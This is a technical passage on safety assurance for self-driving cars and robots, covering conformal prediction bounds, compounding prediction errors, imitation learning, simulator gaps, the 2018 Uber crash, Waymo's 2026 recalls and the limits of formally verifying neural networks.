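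Lee and colleagues propose a detector that keeps two running averages of features, one for inputs it has classed as familiar and one for those classed as unfamiliar. It scores a new input by which average is nearer. Both averages shift as the weather changes, so the comparison stays useful. On a large image benchmark with corruptions, the detector raised AUROC by at least 9 percentage points over earlier methods. In the main tests, however, half of each batch of images was unfamiliar. Unfamiliar objects are much rarer on a road, so the second average would rest on very few examples.

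*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects more broadly that the features of a network trained to tell known labels apart are often a poor guide to whether an input belongs to none of them. Ensembles also get worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs as training data grows, probably because their members agree more on both kinds of input. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect errors, because a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly.

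An imperfect warning is still more useful than none. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system does not rely on a guess as if it were certain. They also suggest that a component's specification could include error bounds from conformal prediction.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes the network as it is and derives a bound from the errors it has made. It works for any network, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps one set of examples out of training for calibration. For the stopping car it works as follows:

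1. Collect n calibration examples, which are images with a known true distance.
2. For each one, compute the error s, here the estimated distance minus the true distance.
3. Choose α, the acceptable probability that the bound fails.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call this error q.

Then, for a new image with error s_new,

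P(s_new ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 3 m, the car should brake at an estimated 46.3 m instead of 43.3 m. In the safety case, q replaces E, the largest overstatement of distance that the car allows for, and "never" becomes "with a probability of at most 10%".

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof. If nothing distinguishes the new error from the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 0.9.

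The condition that nothing distinguishes the new error from the others is called exchangeability. Formally, reordering the 100 errors must not change their joint distribution. Errors on images drawn independently under the same conditions are exchangeable. The guarantee no longer applies if the calibration images come from dry days and the new image comes from a foggy one, because the errors are then not exchangeable.

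The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, the true coverage (the fraction of new errors within the bound) varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) guards against an unlucky set by using a larger error as the bound. With 1,000 calibration runs, its formula gives the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. Coverage is then at least 90% for at least 95% of calibration sets.

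The same method can set the threshold of an alarm. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes calibrating on normal examples, which limits the rate of false alarms, from calibrating on unsafe examples, which limits the rate of missed dangers. A safety case usually needs the second, which requires examples of failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) used runs in which a robot had spilled a bottle to decide when a fallback controller should take over, but nobody can collect collisions with pedestrians in the same way.

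### From one frame to a whole approach

A bound that holds for 90% of frames gives only a weak guarantee in a closed loop. At 20 frames a second, 100 steps take 5 seconds, and the bound may fail in 10 of them. If the failures were independent, the chance of no failure in 100 steps would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Real errors tend to cluster, so runs without a failure are more common, but failures last longer when they occur. Five bad frames in a row made the stopping car hit the obstacle at 28 km/h.

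The simplest way to cover the whole run is a union bound, which uses the fact that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step. To keep the total at 0.1 over 100 steps, each step gets α = 0.1/100 = 0.001, so the calibration set must have at least 999 examples for each step. With 998, the formula requires the 999th smallest of 998 errors, which doesn't exist, so there is no finite bound. With 999, the rank is 1,000 × 0.999 = 999, so q is the largest error in the set, and a single outlier can determine it. Geng and colleagues note that such bounds become too cautious to be practical as the number of steps grows.

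An alternative is to treat a whole run as one example and score it by its largest error:

s = max over t of (estimated distance at step t − true distance at step t)

With 99 recorded approaches and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest of the 99 largest errors. In at least 90% of new approaches, the error then stays within q at every step. Errors in neighbouring frames can be related, because only the approaches have to be exchangeable. But because q is calculated from the largest error in each approach, it can be too cautious for steps where the network is more accurate. If the network is poor at 100 m and excellent at 45 m, the car must still allow for the larger error at 45 m when it decides whether to brake.

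A bound that holds for 90% of approaches is not safe enough for a car. For the bound to be finite, the number of recorded approaches, n, must be at least 1/α − 1, where α is the allowed failure rate. Allowing one failure in a million approaches therefore requires at least 999,999 recorded approaches.

### A robot arm beside a person

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) reached a low failure rate with far less data by also calculating how rarely a wrong prediction leads to contact. Cameras locate 13 joints on a person's body. A network uses the last two seconds of movement to predict each joint's position at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds, and estimates its own uncertainty. Conformal prediction then turns each predicted position and its uncertainty into a sphere that should contain the joint. The calibration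 error is the distance between the predicted and true positions divided by the network's estimated uncertainty, so the spheres grow when the network is less certain. The robot arm carries out a movement only if it can stop before touching any region the person might occupy.

The researchers compared this with an industrial standard, ISO 13855, which assumes that a person can move at 2 m/s in any direction. They also tried scoring each prediction by its largest error, and using the network's stated uncertainty without calibration:

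| Method | Median volume | Predictions with at least one joint outside | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 13855 speed limit | 0.686 m³ | 0.29% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, each joint and moment separately | 0.090 m³ | 1.3% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, largest error per prediction | 0.413 m³ | 0.05% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stated uncertainty, no calibration | 0.011 m³ | 18% | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

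The main method, in the second row, predicts regions 7.6 times smaller than the standard's, which lets the arm keep working closer to a person. Each prediction contains 130 spheres, each for one joint at one moment. A joint was outside its sphere only 0.016% of the time, but 1.3% of predictions had at least one joint outside its sphere. The largest-error version is safer than the standard and its regions are usually smaller, but in the hardest 5% of cases they are at least about twice as large.

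The last column comes from a product:

dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × P(prediction fails) × P(contact, given that it fails)

The arm makes 900,000 checks an hour. To estimate the last factor, Thumm and colleagues placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated arm 265 billion times and counted four dangerous contacts for the main method. This gives at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour at 99.999% confidence, just below the 10⁻⁶ limit for the safety level that such robots commonly need.

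The 99.999% figure rests on narrow evidence. The 265 billion placements reuse only 436 failed predictions, all from recordings of one person. The calibration data came from one other person. The rate of 0.016% is above the method's 0.01% target, as one would expect if the two people's movements are not quite exchangeable. The researchers also removed test movements faster than 2 m/s, because the standard assumes there are none. They state that the figure assumes a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour, and that it is necessary but not sufficient for certification, which also requires things like redundant hardware.

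The system also has an out-of-distribution detector. When it flags an image, the software discards the new pose and reuses its earlier prediction, so the arm doesn't stop at every alarm. The detector distinguished normal images from a data set of tiger poses almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. Yet filtering out flagged inputs removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions, because the detector classed nearly all the inputs that led to failures as normal.

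### Dangerous situations and people who react

Conformal coverage is an average over situations, so the failures may all occur in the dangerous ones. If 5% of approaches take place in fog, a bound that holds in 95% of clear approaches and in none of the foggy ones still covers slightly more than 90% overall. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) points out that a bound of constant width is wider than necessary in easy scenes and too narrow in critical ones. It proposes learning a score that depends on the context.

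Geng and colleagues address the same problem with bounds that depend on the state. They divide the states into regions, score each run by its largest error within a region, and give each region its own q and its own share of α. They then combine the regions with a union bound. With 7 regions and a total α of 0.05, each region needs at least 139 runs, whereas a union bound over 90 time steps would need 1,799.

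They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, with a network that estimates the car's position from blurred images. They used the bounds to calculate every position the car might reach over 90 steps. The total width of those ranges was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best method with bounds that vary by time. Test coverage was 95.2% compared with 94.2%, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. The gain was slight for a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. At 97.5% coverage, they could show that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls, compared with 19.99 cm using the older method.

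Such regions separate corners from straights but not fog from clear air, because the state does not include fog. Designers could add regions for weather, but they would then need enough calibration runs in each kind of weather and a reliable way to tell which kind the car is in.

Another objection is that the robot's own actions change the distribution. If engineers record pedestrians around a slow car, use the data to justify a smaller safety margin, and then let the car drive closer, the pedestrians will behave differently, so the old recordings will no longer be exchangeable with new observations.

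Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated this with a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car and a predictor that ignores the reaction. They wanted the pedestrian to stay within a certain radius of the predicted path in 90% of runs. When they calibrated the radius only once, coverage fell to nearly zero. When they recalibrated after every change of policy, coverage was still near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the policy had settled.

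Their remedy starts with a very large radius and shrinks it in rounds. After each round, the new radius is

r = q + β × (largest change in the car's actions)

where q comes from the latest runs and β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's actions. This kept coverage at 90% while the radius shrank. The guarantee requires a valid β and a first radius that is already safe, and for real pedestrians both are hard to establish. Not every setting is this sensitive. In a second simulation, a small drone flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions, and all the methods avoided collisions in every run, including the ones that ignored reactions.

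Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the bound during operation. For a 90% target, one rule widens the bound by 9 cm after each failure and narrows it by 1 cm after each success, so the bound stops drifting when one step in ten fails. The method doesn't assume that the data are exchangeable, but *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) objects that its guarantee covers only the long-run average and requires a long warm-up. The failures can also come all at once, and a car may hit someone before the bound widens. The paper's method simulates how people would respond to each plan and recalculates the bounds before the robot moves, so its guarantee depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

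## Inaccurate models: prediction errors that grow over time

Simulated pedestrians are only one of the models that a driverless car or a robot depends on. A model here is anything that stands in for part of the world when software, or the people who design it, work out what will happen next. The perception network is a model of the present. Most of the others concern the future, and each can be wrong in its own way:

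- A dynamics model f̂ predicts the machine's next state from its current state and action. Its error in one step is the difference between f̂(x, u) and the state that actually follows.
- A motion forecast predicts where other people and vehicles will be. Its error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at each future moment. If the forecast gives several paths with probabilities, it can also err by giving almost no probability to what the person then does.
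- A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings, or a compressed version of them, for a given action. Its error is the difference between predicted and actual readings. A small average difference can hide a serious mistake, because a predicted image may match nearly every pixel and leave out a child.
- A simulator combines the machine, its sensors and its surroundings in a virtual world. For certification, its error is the difference between how often the machine fails in simulation and how often it fails in reality.
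- A policy has assumptions built into it, such as dry-road grip or a safety driver who is watching. An assumption is either true or false in a given situation, so it has no error in metres.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a dynamics model is wrong by at most ε in any single step. To predict several steps ahead, the software feeds each prediction back in as the starting point for the next. Let e_t be the distance between the predicted and true states after t steps, and let L be the largest factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two nearby states in one step. The next prediction then has two sources of error. It starts from the wrong state, which contributes at most L·e_t, and the model adds a new error of at most ε:

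e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + ε

If the first state is exact, then e₁ ≤ ε, e₂ ≤ ε(1 + L), e₃ ≤ ε(1 + L + L²), and so on. The sum after T steps is

e_T ≤ ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

for any L other than 1. With L = 1.1, ε = 0.05 m and T = 20, this is 2.9 m. After 40 steps it is 22 m. If L is exactly 1, errors only add up, and the bound after 20 steps is 20 × 0.05 = 1 m. If L is 0.9, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 0.5 m, however long the prediction runs.

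L depends more on the physics than on the quality of the model. A ball in a bowl returns to the bottom from any starting point, so L is below 1. For a cup near the edge of a table, L is above 1, because a centimetre can make the difference between the next push moving it and knocking it off. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that one of the main reasons embodied AI is hard to secure is that the same action can be safe in one physical state and hazardous in a slightly different one. They conclude that checking an action once, before the machine carries it out, is not enough.

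The formula gives an upper limit, and real errors are often much smaller because some of them cancel. But a safety argument that uses the formula needs values of ε and L that hold for every state the machine might reach, including those it reaches because of its own errors. When f̂ is a large neural network, it is seldom possible to find such values without making them too cautious to be useful. Test data gives only an average error on the states tested.

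New sensor readings correct the prediction many times a second, so machines with mediocre models can still work well. A prediction only has to stay accurate for as long as the machine needs to change what it is doing, which for a car is roughly the time it takes to stop.

### The stopping car on a wet road

On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the stopping car needs 60 m instead of 43.3 m. After its half-second reaction time, it brakes for 5 s instead of 3.3 s.

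Suppose the car's dynamics model still uses the dry-road deceleration of 6 m/s². Over one 0.05 s step, this makes the predicted speed wrong by only 0.1 m/s, which is hard to notice. But the speed error grows with every step, and the position error grows faster still. After t seconds of braking, the car is t² metres farther along than predicted: 1 m after one second, 4 m after two and 9 m after three. When the model predicts that the car has stopped, the real car is 11.1 m past the predicted stopping point, still moving at 6.7 m/s, and needs another 5.6 m to stop. These two distances add up to the missing 16.7 m.

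The car could detect the mistake soon after it starts to brake by comparing the measured deceleration with the predicted one. By then it's too late to stop in time, because the policy waits until the remaining distance is just enough for a dry road. The designers have to account for uncertain grip before then. They can have the car start braking at 60 m in all weather, a simple version of what controllers that allow for bounded model error do systematically. They can have it measure the grip in advance with short, light braking. Or they can lower the speed to 16.7 m/s (60 km/h), at which 43.3 m is enough even on the wet road.

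A wet road also makes other forecasts harder, because the car must predict where a pedestrian will be 5.5 s ahead instead of 3.8 s. For a forecast that runs in steps of 0.1 s with L = 1.1 and ε = 0.05 m, the error bound grows from 18 m to 94 m. Both bounds are too large to help the car decide whether to brake.

### Policies that copy an expert

Many driving and robot policies learn by imitation: a network learns to reproduce what an expert did in recorded situations. Such a policy is a model of the expert, and its errors can also build up. Suppose that at each step, in the situations an expert gets into, the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε. One wrong action might take a car halfway over a lane marking. No expert demonstration covers that position, so in the worst case every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, and the expected number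 of bad steps is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is about 5 bad steps. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the figure would be 0.1. Doubling the length to 200 steps gives about 20 bad steps, four times as many. Ross and Bagnell (2010) described this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

A year later Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works in rounds:

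1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

The training data then includes the half-crossed lane marking and how the expert recovers from it. The expected number of bad steps falls to roughly uTε. Here u is the largest number of bad steps that one wrong action causes if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in situations the learner gets into. With u = 5 and the same ε and T as before, uTε is 0.5. In a kart-racing video game, the researchers' policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, while ordinary imitation barely improved with more data.

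The learner's falls do no harm in a game, but on a road, step 2 puts a half-trained policy in charge of a car. Step 3 then asks a person to judge the right steering angle without feeling the car respond. The linear growth also requires that the car can recover from mistakes. If one wrong action sends it off a bridge, u is as large as T.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) showed that plain imitation need not suffer quadratic growth. If training penalizes the policy according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, and the expert and the learner each follow one fixed rule throughout, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T. This is partly because longer demonstrations contain more examples. With n demonstrations of T steps there are nT examples, so the error rate ε can shrink like 1/(nT), and T²ε grows like T/n. The paper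 also shows that, without further assumptions, asking the expert for more guidance during training cannot improve on this in general.

That is good news for tasks with a short list of possible actions, but a learned steering angle is almost never exactly the expert's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some control problems, any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from expert demonstrations makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with T. This happens even when the physical system is stable, so that disturbances die out by themselves under the expert's control. The proof does not cover two designs popular in robotics: policies that commit to several actions at a time and policies that choose randomly in a way that depends on the situation. It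 also doesn't apply if the demonstrations are varied enough, which supports the old practice of recording an expert's recoveries as well as the expert's best driving.

### Simulators, and why optimizers find their mistakes

Engineers can safely let a half-trained policy drive in a simulator, but what they learn depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. He et al. write the true failure rate as an average over scenarios, whose probabilities depend on the dynamics of the machine, φ, and of its surroundings, π (not the policy here). A simulator generates scenarios from estimates of these dynamics, φ̂ and π̂. Running more simulations reduces the random error of the average but doesn't bring the estimates closer to the true dynamics. Suppose 2% of a car's real trips are on wet roads, and it crashes on 1 in 1,000 of those. It then crashes on a wet road in 1 of every 50,000 trips, but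 a simulator with only dry roads would miss these crashes even after millions of trips.

Some parts of a car's surroundings are easier to model than others. The car does not affect the weather, so weather records are a fair guide to future weather. People do react to the car, and He and colleagues suggest treating their reactions as if they came from an adversary, within the limits that law and common knowledge allow.

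Optimization makes prediction errors worse. A planner picks the action with the best predicted result, and some predictions look good only because the model is wrong about them. A model can therefore be right on average and still be badly wrong about the actions a planner chooses. Suppose a planner compares 100 ways of passing a cyclist, all of which would actually leave a gap of 1 m. If the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the largest of the 100 errors will average 2.5 standard deviations. The predicted gap for the chosen manoeuvre will then average about 2.25 m. With 1,000 options, it rises to about 2.6 m. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse.

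Training a policy in a simulator searches over far more than 1,000 options. If the virtual floor grips a robot's foot slightly too well, training will favour gaits that need the extra grip. A common defence is to vary the uncertain parameters at random during training, so that the policy gains little from exploiting any single wrong value. For the stopping car, a designer might pick the available braking at random between 3 and 7 m/s² for each run. This protects against errors in the parameters the designer thought to vary.

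Another defence is to correct the model with measurements. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose joints contain springs, motors and control electronics that respond with a delay. They moved the robot's legs for less than four minutes, collecting more than a million samples from its 12 joints. They then trained a small network to predict the torque each joint would produce, and added it to the simulator. On movements of the finished walking policy, the network's average error was 0.97 newton metres, compared with 5.74 for a model that assumes an ideal motor with an instant response.

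Policies from the corrected simulator worked on the real robot without further training. At a commanded speed of 1.6 m/s, the robot ran at 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s in reality. Policies trained with the ideal motor, or with a hand-tuned model of its delays, could not take a step without falling. So a good part of the gap between simulation and reality came from the motor, a component that the engineers could isolate and measure. The learned model's error was 0.74 on data held back from its training and higher on the walking policy's movements. Part of that increase probably arose because optimization leads a policy into movements the data did not contain.

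Learned world models may replace hand-built simulators. A network trained on enough driving video can generate the next seconds of a scene for a chosen action, including rain, reflections and people, which are laborious to program. Each generated frame is the input for the next, so its errors grow by the same formula as a dynamics model's. However, they are harder to notice. A conventional simulator with a wrong friction value gives the same wrong answer each time, and an engineer can look the value up. A world model has no such value to check, and its predicted video may still look realistic after a pedestrian wrongly fades out of it. Some researchers use generative models in place of cameras in safety proofs, which then depend on how closely the generated images match those from a real camera.

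### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car of Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB's accident report includes a record of what the software computed in the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
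| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Input uncertainty is a poor explanation for the crash. Street lights lit the road, the software reported no sensor failures, and it tracked an object in roughly the right place from 5.6 s before impact. At 3.9 s before impact, the car was 74 m from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s. The car in the stopping example, travelling at the same speed, needs 43.3 m to stop.

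The software never labeled the woman a pedestrian, but a car should also avoid a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object in its path. The perception error was fatal because of the way the prediction software used the labels. It forecast each object's path from the object's earlier positions and the typical goal of its type, such as following the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Each time, it treated the woman, who had been walking steadily toward the car's lane, as a new object with no history and predicted that she would stay where she was.

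The prediction model assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still use the observed speed to predict that such a person would cross, but only if it had continually labeled the person a pedestrian.

Either of two repairs might therefore have been enough. With a steady label of "pedestrian", the existing prediction software could have worked out that she was crossing. If the software had kept her position history, her sideways movement would have been visible even with the wrong labels. This is an inference from the design, but it explains why the failure can't be assigned clearly to perception or prediction. The fault lay largely in the information passed between the two. The constant relabeling was a sign of uncertainty, but the software passed on only the latest label. Ma and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of embodied AI, in which components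 rarely pass their uncertainty on to one another, so a machine commits to an action when it should slow down.

False assumptions in the policy removed the remaining chances to avoid or soften the collision. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software delayed braking for one second in an emergency and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking at a television programme on a phone. The design also did not allow maximum braking just to soften an impact it could no longer prevent.

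Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. That is plausible, but Uber made many changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much this one helped. The result also concerns a crash that the engineers already knew in detail.

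### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recall over a towed truck is a much clearer case of prediction error. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. Several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo stated that its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle in that position. The cars had therefore evidently detected something. The second collision also shows why a fleet's errors are not independent, because every car runs the same model and makes the same mistake in the same scene.

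The causes of the 2026 recalls are harder to determine. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its reports for both the flood recall and the first recall over freeway construction zones, so the evidence about cause comes from the descriptions of the defect and the list of events.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The surface of a flood does not reveal its depth, so the car's input was uncertain, and its policy apparently treated slowing down as a sufficient response. The filing does not establish whether the software underestimated the depth or estimated a high risk and gave it too little weight.

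Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding, but it did not change how the cars judge water. It therefore relies on other models, namely the weather forecast and the map of roads that flood. In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in Dallas and five other cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

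In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was going on. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the Phoenix cars did not recognize the signs, which is a perception error. It blamed the Bay Area incidents on software that wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. Those two faults need different remedies, but the wording doesn't specify how many of the seven cars had each.

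The software update of June 2026 addressed both. It improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo told NHTSA that its fix for the school-bus fault had also changed priorities, so that staying stopped for the bus now ranks above getting out of another vehicle's way. In both cases, a car may have perceived the scene fairly accurately and still ranked its options wrongly.

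Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars had eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Perhaps the software mistook the police for ordinary slow traffic, but that is a guess.

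California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide, and on 19 November it filed a recall that appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It described the circumstances as unusual and is still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The published accounts of this recall don't explain why the cars entered closed lanes. It is reasonable to suspect that the two faults from May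 were incompletely repaired, but new faults are also possible.

**Manual traffic control.** Waymo filed another recall the same day, over a collision on 8 May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* retells the company's account. A police officer directing traffic at a junction signaled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. The car moved off once the junction seemed clear and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle.

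TecnoAndroid concludes that the software kept no memory of the officer's signal. That fits the sequence of events well, but the software might also have stored the signal and let it expire too soon, or given it less weight than an apparently clear junction. Either way, the car behaved as if an instruction lapses when the person who gave it is out of sight. Better cameras would not have fixed this, because the officer was hidden. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and completed it on 6 November.

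California's freeway ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Replaying the May and November incidents with new software would provide some evidence, but it wouldn't test how the cars handle new arrangements of cones and police cars. The June update was already a response to known incidents.

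## Analyzing a neural network: specifications, complexity and bounds

Replaying an incident tests a network only on the images from that incident. Formal verification requires a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Engineers often say such proofs are out of reach because neural networks "cannot be analyzed", which combines three separate claims: that nobody can write down what the network should do, that its structure doesn't help with the analysis, and that proofs take too much computation. The claim about requirements is largely true for a network that processes camera images. The claim about structure is only half true, and the computation needed for a proof depends heavily on which inputs it has to cover.

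### The missing requirement

The requirement for the radar version of the stopping car's brake is a one-line formula. Nobody has a comparable formula that defines, in terms of pixel values, when an image shows a pedestrian, and if one existed, it could itself be used as the pedestrian detector.

Aircraft collision avoidance is a rare case in which a complete specification exists. ACAS Xu advises a drone whether to turn left or right to avoid another aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft and computed the best advice for every point on a grid of distances, headings and speeds. The raw result takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced table exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight computer has about 512 MB of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). A neural network can compress the table, which then specifies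 exactly what the network should output.

Christensen and colleagues compare the network with the table at every grid point and store the right answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these stored corrections first and uses the network only where there is no correction. On simplified, open-source versions of the task, their networks reproduced at least 97% of the table's entries, and the stored corrections supplied the rest.

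This guarantees the right output at all grid points but not between them. An earlier study of the same idea divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Even a network that agrees perfectly with the table is only as good as the table, which can contain errors because it depends on a model of how aircraft fly.

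No such table exists for camera images, so researchers usually prove a substitute property, local robustness. They take an image y₀ that a person has labeled, choose a small number ε, and require that

label(y) = label(y₀) for every image y in which no pixel differs from y₀ by more than ε.

This avoids defining a pedestrian, because a person only has to recognize one in a single image. For a network that estimates distance, the equivalent requirement might be that the estimate changes by less than 1 m.

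One such proof covers far more images than anyone could test. With ε equal to 2 grey levels, each pixel can take five values, so a 1,024-pixel image has about 5¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁷¹⁶, permitted variants. But these are a tiny share of all possible images of that size, and they all look nearly the same to a person. Even the next frame from a moving car usually falls outside the set, because pixels at the edge of an obstacle change from light to dark as the obstacle grows in the image. Robustness proofs for a thousand photographs would show that tiny changes to those photographs don't matter, but not that the network recognizes pedestrians.

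### Proofs that AI writes for ordinary software

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced machine-checked proofs, written by the AI model Claude, for 123 open-source software libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has 600,000. Nobody has to read them, because a separate program, Rocq, checks them. Each guarantee holds only for the properties and inputs stated in the proof, and only for single-threaded programs in a modelled Linux environment.

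People could not realistically have written proofs on this scale by hand. AI could certainly also help verify the code that runs a car's perception network. A proof that this code never crashes would be useful, because a software crash at 20 m/s would leave the car unable to detect what is around it. But even when the code runs the network without error, the network can still classify a pedestrian as a shadow.

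The difference is where the requirement comes from. Claude derived its specifications from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. "Does not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any program. Sometimes the code itself provides a fuller requirement. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads a program and generates a theorem that any correct translation of it into another language must satisfy. No original program defines "pedestrian", so such a tool would have nothing from which to generate a theorem.

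Even ordinary code is harder to check when nobody has stated what it should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a trial on 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule that the software was supposed to follow. When Claude Mythos 5 tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found 8 of the bugs if it had to infer the rule and all 21 if the researchers stated it. Code review found 11 without the stated rule and 20 with it. Part of the gain came from a hint about where to look, because the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke. Still, the code and the model were the same in both conditions. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that the new companies selling AI verification face the same limit, because somebody has to specify how an application should behave before an AI system can prove that it does.

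### What the structure of a network gives away

Running every line of a network's code reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned, so testers try to cover its neurons instead. A neuron is the nearest thing to a branch in hand-written code because it is either on or off. Most of the networks that researchers verify use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where z is the sum of the neuron's inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The neuron is on and outputs z if z is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. A tester can often switch each neuron on and off with a modest collection of images, but covering every combination is impossible in practice. Even an ACAS Xu network, with only 300 neurons, allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on/off patterns. The patterns also have no labels, such as "intruder on the left", to show testers what they represent.

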